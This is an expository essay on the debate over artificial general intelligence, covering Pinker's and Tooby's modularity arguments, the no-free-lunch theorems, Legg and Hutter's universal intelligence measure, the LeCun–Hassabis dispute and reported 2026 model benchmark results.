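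Unlike Pinker, the roboticist Rodney Brooks gave the magazine's readers a test for true artificial general intelligence (AGI), which made his view easier to check. He said that an AGI would need at least the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. He thought that building such a machine might take 10 years or 100, and strongly suspected that truly artificial intelligences would not arrive before 2030.

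### Tooby's iron law

In 2015 the website Edge asked scientists and writers what they thought about machines that think. Tooby (2015), in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, replied that AI researchers had misunderstood what they were trying to build, because they pictured intelligence as a single substance and hoped to get more of it by adding neurons, transistors or special chips. According to his iron law, "a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others".

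Tooby reasoned that the world contains endless detail and that any brain or computer is tiny by comparison. A useful program therefore has to discard nearly everything and keep only what matters for its own job. For example, a program for following moving objects can ignore facial expressions, which makes it useless for judging whether someone is angry. Tooby concluded that there could be no master algorithm for general intelligence, and that general intelligence would not simply appear once there were enough transistors.

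He expected progress to come from combining many "idiot savants", each brilliant in its own field, such as spatial relations or contagion, and hopeless elsewhere. As engineers added more of them, the collection would be able to do more, though some tasks would always defeat it.

Tooby saw that this would create engineering problems. The system would need a way to predict when each specialist was likely to help and when it would do harm. Specialists that stored information in different ways would need common formats to exchange it. The system would also need rules about which specialist takes priority, and Tooby knew from experience that these can fail. When he was halfway up a cliff in the Sierra, his terror of falling had interfered with climbing to safety.

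Even so, he was not pessimistic about AI. Evolution had tried only a tiny fraction of all possible programs, so he thought engineers could invent a limitless supply of new specialized programs, some of which would think in ways that no animal does. His forecast was about how machine intelligence would be achieved, and a single learning procedure that became good at many unrelated things would count against it.

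The iron law is plausible for a program of fixed size. If such a program can store only a thousand facts, each fact about chess leaves less room for facts about cooking. But engineers can enlarge the program, and some of what it learns is useful in more than one field. Learning to read, for example, doesn't make a person worse at history. Tooby didn't give a measure of how much ability in one field reduces ability in another, so how strict he meant the law to be is unclear. If the loss is small, or if more memory can make up for it, a program could become intelligent about many things before the law limited it.

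### A contraption of gadgets

Pinker answered the same Edge question in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (Pinker, 2015). He accepted that a machine could in principle match and exceed the human mind, but doubted that it would happen, because there would probably never be enough technological and economic motivation to build one. Just as the inventors of the car did not have to duplicate the horse, a machine that drives a car or predicts an epidemic doesn't need to attract a mate or avoid rotting meat.

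He added that human-level AI was still 15 to 25 years away, "just as it always has been", and that progress was "hype-defyingly slow", so engineers would have plenty of time to notice and fix problems. He admitted that experts had sometimes dismissed advances that then came quickly, but pointed out that they had also promised advances that never came.

The economic argument has a gap, because a general learner doesn't have to be an artificial person. Pinker is surely right that few companies want to manufacture an artificial person with sexual desires and a disgust for carrion. But a company might want one system that can draft contracts, write software and explain chemistry, because training it once could be cheaper than building three systems. Whether it would be cheaper depends on how much the three jobs have in common, and the comparison with cars and horses doesn't settle that.

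Pinker linked his view of the mind to AI most directly in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, an essay in the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*. He had made much the same case a year earlier in his book *Enlightenment Now*. In the essay, he described intelligence as "a contraption of gadgets", meaning software modules that have or acquire knowledge of how to pursue particular goals in particular domains. People have gadgets for finding food, making friends and bringing up children. Computers might get some of the gadgets people have, such as face recognition, and others that people lack, such as a program for simulating the climate. Because each problem needs its own kind of knowledge, he thought it was nonsensical to ask when AI would "exceed human-level intelligence".

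Pinker also argued that faster chips would not be enough to make a machine all-knowing. People gain knowledge by proposing explanations and testing them against reality, and a test can't finish before the events it depends on have happened. A two-year drug trial still takes two years if the computer analysing it becomes a thousand times faster. Reading the whole internet wouldn't be enough either, because it holds a finite amount of data and there is no end of things to know. This is a good argument against a machine that suddenly knows everything, but a much weaker one against a machine that learns what people already know and have written down.

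The essay also describes fairly precisely what neural networks could do at the time. Pinker thought they worked only with a well-defined input and output, an enormous set of training examples, an immediate and exact measure of success, and an environment that did not change. He also thought they could not do tasks that required step-by-step or abstract reasoning. Each system was "an idiot savant", with little ability to take on problems its makers had not set it up to solve. That was a reasonable summary of programs that labelled photographs or played a single board game. Pinker offered it mainly as a reason not to fear a sudden takeover by AI, and he didn't say how long any of these limits would last.

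### The 2022 debate about language models

By 2022 the argument had turned to GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released two years earlier. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had collected examples of its silly mistakes. Others expected larger models to stop making them. In June, Aaronson published Pinker's essay on the dispute on his blog, with his own reply, as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022).

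Pinker separated the scientific question of whether people think and speak as GPT-3 does from the engineering question of whether larger networks are the way to better AI. He pointed out that an aeroplane can outdo a bird while working differently. On the scientific question, he thought the evidence was clearly against GPT-3 as a model of human language. It had trained on half a trillion words, which he put at about 10,000 years of continuous speech, whereas children get pretty good at talking in three years. Children also need other people and things to look at while they learn, but GPT-3 had only text. Hearing children with deaf parents, for example, don't pick up speech from radio and television. A partly trained network also produces nothing like baby talk.

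On the engineering question, Pinker said the concept of general intelligence was meaningless. He defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball strategy that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for one trying to lose, and one that works under professional rules may fail under college rules. So there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He predicted no wonder algorithm, superintelligence or singularity, "just better and better gadgets".

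But Pinker also admitted that large networks had refuted people's intuitions, including his own, about what such systems could do. He thought this was no reason to expect omniscience, and he doubted that larger models would get rid of the mistakes Marcus and Davis had found, because the models had no inner model of the world. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, he said as further evidence that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write articles or legal briefs, except to show off what it could do.

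Andrew Gauthier, a reader of the blog, pointed out a weakness in Pinker's basketball example. Pinker had shown that no single strategy is best under every set of rules, but the same player can learn both sets and choose a different strategy for each. That player can also drive a car and look after a baby. A general intelligence would be more like the player than the strategy. Gauthier's objection seems right, because Pinker's definition shows only that no behaviour is intelligent in every situation. One system might still be able to learn suitable behaviour for a great many situations.

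### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

Aaronson said he had no definition of general intelligence, but could describe something nearly everyone would call superintelligent. His example was an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. (Einstein took about a year and then another ten, or roughly nine hours and four days at that speed.) One way to build it would be to simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. Anyone who thinks the mind is a computation, as Pinker does, has to accept that this is possible in principle.

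Aaronson then added fast copies of the mathematicians John von Neumann and Srinivasa Ramanujan, of Jane Austen and of Pinker, all able to work together. He thought they would soon be the leading intellectual force on Earth. He wanted to show that superintelligence is possible, so that whether it ever arrives is an engineering question, though he did not expect anyone to build AI this way.

Pinker replied that nobody was building AI by copying Einstein's brain. The current method, he said, would be to train a network on billions of physics problems and hope that it absorbed the patterns. He also denied that greater speed would make Einstein an all-round genius, since Einstein was not at his best on quantum physics and believed that only a world government could save mankind from destroying itself. Pinker argued that not everyone would consider a machine superintelligent for producing such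 opinions in seconds.

Pinker's more technical objection was that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, the same combinatorial explosion Tooby and Cosmides had described. Ten extra yes-or-no choices multiply the number of theories by 1,024, so searching a thousand times faster makes it possible to handle only about ten more choices. Pinker said good scientists succeed because they know where to look, and speed doesn't give them that knowledge. They also have to wait for experiments, so making them a thousand times faster would not speed up science by as much.

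Aaronson answered that this changed the example. His AI was a sped-up copy of Einstein, so it already had Einstein's talent for finding short cuts. One could still claim that Einstein at his peak would have achieved little more in a thousand years than he did in his lifetime, but Aaronson considered that a radical position that needed an argument. Ernest Davis, who joined the discussion, came close to giving one. He argued that speeding up a mediocre physicist of 1910 would probably yield thousands of mediocre papers and no breakthrough. Speed and genius therefore seem to be different things, and nobody can be confident about how much more a faster Einstein would have found.

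Pinker's point about experiments still holds, and it limits how fast any AI could transform medicine or particle physics. It applies less to mathematics, where proofs don't need a laboratory. But neither point bears on whether abilities come in separate modules. Einstein could do physics, politics and everyday conversation, whatever parts his brain was made of, and the disagreement was about what would happen if that brain ran faster.

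Aaronson also asked what would follow if Pinker were right and every AI had only a narrow goal, such as proving a particular theorem or writing a successful romantic comedy. If the machines beat the best humans at each of these jobs, people would no longer be needed for any of them. A world full of gadgets could therefore be as strange as a world with one superintelligence.

### The nineteenth-century sceptic

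Pinker and Aaronson continued their debate the following month in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*. Pinker now compared superintelligence with Superman's powers. He said that anyone can define those powers and would recognise them in real life, but no physiology produces all of them. Machines can already fly and detect X-rays, but each uses its own technology. Aaronson thought this was a retreat from calling superintelligence meaningless, because Pinker was now saying that people could recognise it but would never meet it. He also saw no reason to think humans were near the physical limit of intelligence. The birth canal, the need to move about and a shortage of energy had all restricted the size of the brain, and natural selection had never favoured the ability to understand algebraic number theory.

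Pinker replied that imagination misleads people in both directions. The nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners that people predicted in the 1960s never came, because they would be very difficult to make and hardly worth having. He used driving to show how hard it can be for machines to surpass humans at one thing, let alone "everything". Driving has a simple goal and only a few controls, and companies had invested enormous sums in automating it. Pinker said he would have expected AI to overtake human drivers years before, yet it still seemed "years if not decades away". He had therefore been too optimistic about AI in this case, though he had been too pessimistic in others. He added that the methods behind AI's recent successes were useless for many other problems, since no one can cure cancer by training a network on half a trillion diseases and their cures.

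In answer to Pinker's remarks, Aaronson imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic hearing about a digital computer that would let people talk to friends, play music, read books, keep a calendar, order food and do difficult calculations. The sceptic asks what anyone could gain by bundling such different abilities into one device. Aaronson thought his disagreement with Pinker was largely about timing. In his view, the sceptic would have been right to warn the first computer designers that every one of those uses would take immense work, but wrong to conclude from this that the device made no sense. He believed that the best self-driving prototypes, such as Waymo's, were already very close to being as safe as human drivers, at least within one carefully mapped city.

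### Deutsch's washing machine

Pinker still rejected the idea of artificial general intelligence after ChatGPT was released. In a February 2023 interview with the *Harvard Gazette*, he called the idea incoherent, like that of a "general machine". He did find it impressive that ChatGPT could write relevant, well-organised prose without explicit goals or stored facts, which people might have thought were necessary.

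After ChatGPT's release, Pinker defended the same view against the physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, in Walker's podcast conversation *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. Deutsch argued from the universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation that any other computer can. An ordinary laptop is very close to one, except that its memory is limited. Deutsch reasoned that if the brain is a physical object that computes, some program must exist that would make a computer as generally intelligent as a person.

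Pinker accepted this in theory but said that it gave engineers little guidance. Deutsch agreed that the hard part was creating the knowledge needed to write the program. They also agreed that a machine would have to gather new knowledge through experiments, which makes a sudden runaway implausible. They mainly disagreed over whether anyone should want a single system. Pinker said that nobody wants one machine to fly passengers across the Atlantic and perform brain surgery. Specialisation is everywhere in the body and in technology, and he thought it was "just the wrong approach" to hope that ChatGPT would eventually drive.

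Deutsch answered with the example of his washing machine. Fifty years earlier, its electronics would have been a custom circuit that could only run a washing machine. Then general-purpose chips became so cheap that manufacturers found it easier to program one than to design a special circuit. Pinker objected that no one should try to play video games on a washing-machine chip, and that modern games need a powerful graphics chip. Deutsch agreed that some hardware, especially for dealing with the outside world, would always be specialized, but he thought the computation underneath might still be general.

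The example is a good answer to Pinker's claim that specialisation is always more efficient, because here the general device was cheaper. It is weaker evidence about general learners, because somebody still has to write the program that washes clothes, even though the chip can run any program. Aaronson's story about the digital computer has the same limitation. A phone with separate programs for music, maps and messages is one device full of gadgets, and Pinker could accept it without changing his view of intelligence. To challenge that view, a critic needs an example of a single learner that acquires many of these skills without someone writing a program for each.

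Deutsch came closer to this with another example. In 1900, nobody looking for a new source of electricity would have thought to study the uranium atom, so a machine whose designers had limited it to the subjects that seemed relevant then could never have invented nuclear power. Pinker replied that he could see why a machine that could invent it would need no limits on its knowledge, but not why it would need no limits on its goals. This was quite a large concession, because a system that can draw on any field of knowledge to pursue one goal is very different from a gadget with its own small domain.

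### Five predictions

The five predictions about AI below are reconstructed from statements by Pinker and Tooby, who never listed their predictions themselves. Few of these statements included a date or a measure of success, and their wording is often ambiguous. Both men were usually arguing against something else, such as fears of a robot uprising or a theory of human language.

1. No single learner will master many fields. This comes from Tooby's claim in 2015 that there can be no master algorithm, and from Pinker's remark to Deutsch that it seems "fruitless to try to get one system to do everything". Neither of them said how many fields would be too many, or how good a system would have to be to count as having mastered one.

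2. More compute will not suffice. Pinker's "pixie dust" entry of 2008 is the source, along with his later statement that understanding does not follow Moore's law and Tooby's warning about transistor counts. In its strictest form, this is almost impossible to refute, because compute never works alone. Someone always has to provide a program and something to learn from. The riskier version is that adding compute and data to a general learning method will soon stop producing important new abilities.

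3. Gains in one field will not carry over to others. In *Possible Minds*, Pinker described every AI system as an idiot savant with little ability to handle problems outside its original task. Tooby's iron law is stronger, since it implies that getting better at one thing should make a program worse at others. A finding that training on one subject improved a system's results on another would count against both, but most heavily against Tooby.

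4. Perception, movement and common sense will be the hardest. This rests on Pinker's books of 1994 and 1997, and it comes closest to having dates: gardeners and cooks safe for decades, and probably no robot to put away the dishes before 2100. The three abilities need separate checks, because a system might acquire a good deal of common sense from text without ever learning to pick up a plate.

5. Learners without built-in knowledge will need far more data than children do. In his June 2022 essay, Pinker compared GPT-3's 10,000 years of speech with a child's three, a ratio of more than 3,000 to 1. The true gap would be larger still, because no child hears people talking day and night. Pinker presented this as evidence that people don't learn language as GPT-3 does. It becomes a prediction about AI only with the further assumption that engineers won't close the gap unless they build in some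 of the knowledge that, according to Cosmides and Tooby, infants have from the start.

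## Does mathematics rule out a general learner?

Tooby did not prove his iron law that a program intelligent about one thing is stupid about others. The closest mathematical results are the no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s, which people still cite against general-purpose AI. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), Wolpert compared learning procedures by their errors on cases absent from the training data, counting each answer as right or wrong. Loosely speaking, he showed that for any two procedures, each does better than the other on the same number of possible problems. A year later, Wolpert and William Macready published a similar theorem about searching for the best solution to a problem. Averaged over all possible problems, every search method does equally well, so a careful method is no better than random guessing.

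These results apply even to absurd procedures. Researchers often choose between learning procedures by cross-validation, which means holding back some of the data, training each procedure on the rest, and keeping the one that makes the fewest errors on the held-back part. Wolpert also considered "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the one that makes the most errors. Averaged over all possible problems, it does as well as cross-validation.

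### Eight kinds of mushroom

Suppose a learner has to tell which mushrooms are poisonous from three yes-or-no facts: whether they are red or white, whether they have spots, and whether they smell. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of mushroom. A rule labels each kind as poisonous or safe, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

The learner now finds out about six of the eight kinds. All the red ones turn out to be poisonous and all the white ones safe. The two remaining kinds both have spots and a smell, but one is red and the other white. The six observations eliminate 252 of the rules and leave four. This is how many of the last two kinds a learner gets right under each of them, depending on whether it expects the pattern to continue or to reverse:

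| Rule for the last two kinds | Expects the pattern to continue | Expects it to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Red poisonous, white safe | 2 | 0 |
| Both poisonous | 1 | 1 |
| Both safe | 1 | 1 |
| Red safe, white poisonous | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Any other way of guessing also averages one out of two, because each of the last two kinds is poisonous under exactly half of the remaining rules. The same would be true whatever the first six observations had been. Over all 256 rules, then, every learner gets 50% of the unseen cases right. (A learner that remembers the six kinds it has seen still gets seven out of eight right overall, or 87.5%. The theorem is only about new cases.)

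The average gives all four rules the same weight. If we change only these weights, so that the first rule has a 70% chance of being true and the others 10% each, the learner that expects the pattern to continue gets 80% right on average and its rival gets 20%.

The theorems therefore don't support Tooby's iron law. When a learner predicts that patterns will continue, its failure in the fourth row cancels its success in the first. If all possible worlds count equally, every gain comes with an equal loss, and being smart about one thing does mean being stupid about another. But this learner's losses come in worlds where redness is a sign of poison six times and then becomes a sign of safety, and they needn't come in history or cooking. To derive the law, we would have to show that the losses fall on subjects that exist in our world, which the theorems don't do.

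The no-free-lunch theorems don't favour specialists over general learners. Averaged over all possible yes-or-no rules, a frog's bug detector gets 50% of unseen cases right, just as a general learner does. The detector works in practice only because of a fact about insects, and a general learner can benefit from facts about the world too.

The scoring method also matters. Wolpert noted that with some scores, such as squared error, some procedures are better than others without any assumption about the world. A learner that gives every new mushroom a 50% chance of being poisonous has an average squared error of 0.25, while one that always commits to a definite answer averages 0.5. The first learner does better only because it hedges, and it has learned nothing about mushrooms.

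### How regular is the real world?

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real problems are very unlike the average problem in the theorems. They measure regularity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them. A trillion random digits usually require a program about as long as the digits themselves.

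Nearly all possible data are random. Among strings of zeros and ones of a given length, at most 1 in about 500,000 has a description even 20 digits shorter than the string. An average over all possible problems is therefore almost entirely an average over problems with no pattern to find. It isn't surprising that no learner does well on them.

Real data can usually be compressed a great deal. Goldblum and colleagues showed this by storing a trained network and a list of corrections to its predictions instead of a dataset's labels. When the network predicts the labels well, this can save space. It took much less space than storing the labels for most of the tabular datasets they tried and for two standard photo datasets.

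A learner that prefers simple rules should therefore do well in many different fields, and there is a mathematical guarantee to this effect:

error on new cases ≤ error in training + √((*K* ln 2 + ln(1/*δ*)) ÷ 2*n*)

*K* is the length in bits of the description of the learner's rule, *n* is the number of training examples, and *δ* is the chance that the guarantee fails. With 100,000 examples and a 1% chance of failure, a rule that takes 1,000 bits to describe can do at most about 6 percentage points worse on new cases than in training. For a rule of 50,000 bits, the margin is about 42 points, which is nearly useless. The guarantee holds for any subject, but it assumes that the new cases come from the same source as the old ones.

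To test whether networks have such a preference, Goldblum and colleagues took tables about subjects such as advert clicks and flight delays, turned each row into a small picture with one pixel per column, and trained convolutional networks on the pictures. Engineers designed these networks for photographs, on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related and that the same patterns can appear anywhere in the picture. Neither assumption makes sense for a table. The networks still predicted new rows well, and a guarantee like the one above explained most of their success.

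In another experiment, they gave GPT-3 number sequences produced by arithmetic formulas. For example, (2 + *i*) × *i* gives 0, 3, 8, 15 as *i* goes from 0 to 3. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell roughly exponentially as the formula behind it got longer. Larger versions of GPT-3 gave simple sequences a higher probability than smaller versions did.

GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training text, so Goldblum and colleagues also tested an untrained GPT-2, an earlier language model, with random weights. It too produced simple, repetitive sequences far more often than chance would, though training made the preference stronger. This is their most telling experiment because it shows that some of the preference comes from the network's design.

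### Preferring simple rules without forbidding complicated ones

A preference for simplicity would be a handicap if it kept a learner from finding complicated rules when they were needed to fit the data. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, recommends a "soft" inductive bias, in which the learner can represent a huge variety of rules but prefers simple ones that fit the data. Enough evidence can overcome this preference.

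Goldblum and colleagues tried this with two image-recognition networks, a small one that did better on small collections of photographs and a large one that did better on a big collection. They combined the two and added a penalty for relying on the large one. The combination did well on collections of both sizes, so nobody had to choose a network to suit the amount of data.

They also calculated how risky it would be to let a program choose among learners. If it tested 100 million models on the same 20,000 examples and picked the best, there would be a more than 99% chance that the chosen model's error on new examples was within 3.4 percentage points of its error in the test. Even if every field did need its own learner, an automatic procedure could choose it. Tooby had listed predicting when each specialist would help as one of the hard problems of building a mind from specialists. However,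 the calculation covers only the choice among the 100 million models, which somebody would still have to supply.

### How much is built in?

Networks also exploit regularities other than simplicity. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) lists several preferences built into standard designs. For instance, a network with many layers favours complicated rules that it can build out of simpler ones. Attention, the scoring of earlier words described above, treats its inputs the same in any order unless the designers add information about position.

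*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) discusses two regularities of language that match the learning biases of language models. Words that depend on each other tend to be close together, and a small change to a sentence usually doesn't change its whole interpretation. The paper also describes a 2024 experiment in which language models learned English more easily than any of the altered, "impossible" versions the researchers tested, though the models can learn such versions too. Some of these biases may be specific to language, while others may help with many different tasks.

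So a standard network is far from a blank slate, but its designers can describe most of what they build into it very briefly. Goldblum and colleagues point to a nearly state-of-the-art vision model whose code fits into 280 characters. That figure somewhat understates how much is built in, since the code calls a large library of ready-made software, and a short instruction can still impose a strong preference. Even so, 280 characters are too few to hold the subject-by-subject knowledge that Tooby and Cosmides thought a learner needed.

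The evidence for shared regularities has limits. People collect tables of flight delays because they expect something in the table to predict the delays, so researchers' datasets are probably more regular than the world in general. The experiment with the pictures also shows only that an unsuitable network can do well, and a network designed for tables might have done better. Some simple rules are also hard for transformers, which perform a limited amount of computation on each input. According to Goldblum and colleagues, they fail on some simple recursive problems.

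Wolpert's result also applies to the weights given to possible worlds, because as many weightings favour one learner as favour its rival. No experiment or argument can prove, without assuming something, that the world will stay as regular as it has been. David Hume raised this philosophical problem in the eighteenth century, and it affects modules just as much as general learners, because natural selection fits modules to past environments.

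### Legg and Hutter's measure

In his 2022 essay on Aaronson's blog, Pinker supported his view that general intelligence is a meaningless concept by saying that no logician had ever outlined a "normative model" of it, meaning a standard for how an ideally intelligent system would behave. In fact, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed one fifteen years earlier, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and concluded that it "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Pinker's own definition is similar, but he took it to mean that every goal and environment has its own intelligence. Legg and Hutter instead combined an agent's results in all environments into one score:

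*Υ*(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Here *π* is the agent, any system that receives information and chooses actions. An environment, *μ*, is anything the agent can interact with, such as a game or a maze, and it gives the agent rewards that define the goal. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate.

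*K*(*μ*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, so 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) gives simple environments more weight. Each extra bit of description halves the weight. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of about one thousandth, and one with 20 bits has about one millionth.

Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments, and they chose these particular weights to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. Intelligence tests reward much the same preference. If a test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when *k* is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and it gives 58 when *k* is 5. Almost everyone would consider 10 the more intelligent answer.

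On this measure, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because it excels in one fairly complex environment and is useless in the rest. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards scores higher. Legg and Hutter were unsure how people would score, but thought they might not do much better than some learning programs, because much of the brain is devoted to handling information from the human senses.

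An imaginary agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. When critics objected that the no-free-lunch theorems make universal intelligence impossible, Legg and Hutter replied that the theorems don't apply, because their measure doesn't weight all environments equally. They conceded that some other theorem might limit the agents that a computer can run, but they knew of none.

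### Simple in which language?

Nobody can calculate this score exactly. No program can find the shortest description of every possible piece of data, so *K* can't be computed in general, and AIXI can't run on a real computer. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to turn the definition into a practical test by approximating it. The measure can still be useful as an ideal even though nobody can compute it.

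A deeper problem is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. The choice of language matters little when predicting a sequence. One language can imitate another using a translation program of fixed length, so changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that this guarantee does not extend to an agent that has to act.

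They constructed languages that make AIXI dogmatic. For any habit, such as always doing nothing, a suitable language has a very short program for a world that behaves normally while the agent keeps to the habit, but never rewards it again once it breaks the habit. Because the program is so short, AIXI assigns this world a high probability. It therefore never breaks the habit, unless it expects almost no reward from keeping it. While it keeps to the habit, everything it observes is consistent with this world, so it never learns that the punishment isn't real. An AIXI with the habit of predicting only every third digit correctly in a string of zeros and ones would do worse than someone tossing a coin.

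The choice of language affects the scores too. Any program that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum under some choice of language. Hutter, who had co-invented the measure, concluded with Leike that it is "entirely subjective".

They considered these languages unnatural but knew of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. More exploration would help the agent escape its dogmas, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also notes, but exploring everything means trying actions that could be disastrous. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects a premise of the measure, that simplicity is a reason to weight environments this way.

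Pinker was therefore wrong that nobody had outlined a normative model, but the model doesn't provide a single ranking of minds that everyone has to accept. The ranking depends on the choice of language, which determines which worlds count for more, and the same kind of weighting decided the mushroom example. Generality is thus relative to a range of problems, but it is still meaningful, just as physical fitness is meaningful even though swimmers and weightlifters would weight the tests differently.

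### LeCun against Hassabis

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, disputes that even human intelligence is general. While he was still at Meta, he told an audience in Paris that it is "actually quite specialized", as Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* records. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he later said on a podcast that people's sense of being general is an illusion. He gave the example of chess, which people play terribly compared with machines because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory.

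Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered on X in December 2025 that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that, under the no-free-lunch theorems, any finite system must specialise to some extent in the kind of data it learns from. But he argued that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, so they could in theory learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He found it more remarkable that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess than that they play it imperfectly.

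LeCun and three co-authors replied in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They say that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They cite the no-free-lunch theorems against any definition of general intelligence that covers everything computable. They also argue that a system with finite energy does better to spend it on a few tasks, because the share left for each task approaches zero as the number of tasks grows without limit.

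They have a good answer to the argument from Turing machines. The chip in a washing machine is also nearly universal in that sense, but it doesn't learn. How general a learner is depends on what it can learn with the time and data it actually has. Hassabis's point about chess is better, because it shows that people can learn things natural selection didn't prepare them for. But people invent games that people can play, so those games aren't a fair sample of all possible games.

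The argument about energy is separate from the theorems, and it depends on how much the tasks share. Suppose that each of 1,000 tasks takes 100 units of training, 90 of which teach knowledge that all the tasks need. Training 1,000 separate systems would take 100,000 units, but a single system that learned the common part once would need only 10,090. If the tasks had nothing in common, a single system would save nothing, and the tasks might even interfere with each other. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that related tasks can help each other, but warn about tasks that compete for a network's capacity.

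Their main example is that an AI that folds proteins shouldn't also fold laundry. They doubt that a system with both jobs would match a specialist at either, unless it developed specialised parts of its own. They concede a lot with that exception, because a single learner with specialised parts is still a single learner. They also agree that methods that use more compute tend to beat those that rely on built-in knowledge of a subject. Their case for specialisation is therefore very different from Tooby's. They want engineers to concentrate on particular tasks, but expect that building a protein-folding system will require less and less knowledge of proteins.

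They propose that the field aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to surpass people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. Most people would call such a system general. The two sides disagree about how to build AI, but much of this dispute is over the word "general". Neither man was arguing that the language models of the day were already general. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that both had said at Davos that such models were not a path to human-level intelligence.

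The no-free-lunch theorems rule out a learner that does better than chance on new cases when every conceivable rule counts equally, and one that is the best at every conceivable problem. No person, animal or specialised program meets either standard. The theorems leave open whether one learner could become good at law, chemistry, cooking and most other things people do. Those subjects belong to the same regular world, and researchers have to find out by experiment how much a learner can carry over from one to another.

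## Did a single learning system become good at many things?

Until about 2018, AI developers usually built a separate program for each task. A translation team trained a network only on pairs of translated sentences, and other teams built their own systems for speech, photographs or chess. Researchers then found that they could train one network on general text and adapt copies of it to tasks such as sorting reviews or answering questions, using far fewer examples for each task than before.

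GPT-3 often made the separate copies unnecessary. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI showed that a user could describe a task in ordinary words, add a few worked examples and get an answer from the same unchanged network. It translated French, answered trivia questions and did arithmetic, but its skill was uneven. It added two-digit numbers perfectly but got fewer than one in ten five-digit sums right.

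### GPT-6 Astra in different fields

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced a new language model in September 2026, gives its results on several dozen tests. These are some of the least alike, with the best score that OpenAI lists for a Claude model, made by its rival Anthropic:

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-6 Astra | Best Claude model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Answer hard multiple-choice science questions | 96.0% | 93.7% |
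| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | Write code that a real project could accept | 53.3% | 53.5% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Use ordinary desktop programs | 72.6% | 70.2% |
| HealthBench Professional | Answer medical questions | 63.4% | 60.9% |
| OpenScore String Quartets | Transcribe printed sheet music | 0.84 out of 1 | not listed |
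| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer experts' questions in many subjects | 57.2% | 65.0% |

OpenAI's previous model had scored only 0.19 on the sheet music.

The percentages don't all mean the same thing. OSWorld gives partial credit for unfinished tasks, and OpenAI used an offline version of it. OpenAI reports Astra's best result at any setting for how long the model thinks, and on FrontierCode it gave Astra extra instructions about writing clean code. The mathematics score is also less independent than it looks. Vellum, a software company, relays a warning from Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, that OpenAI paid for the test's development and has exclusive access to part of it.

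OpenAI also gave Astra "targeted training for professional environments", so not all of this breadth came from training on general text. Engineers still work on particular skills one at a time, much as Pinker expected, but they add those skills to the same network.

TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) records that three large American developers released newer models that month. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, up from 65.0% for the previous version. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new models also designed three working electronic devices and turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check in 30 hours. These are Anthropic's own claims about its product.

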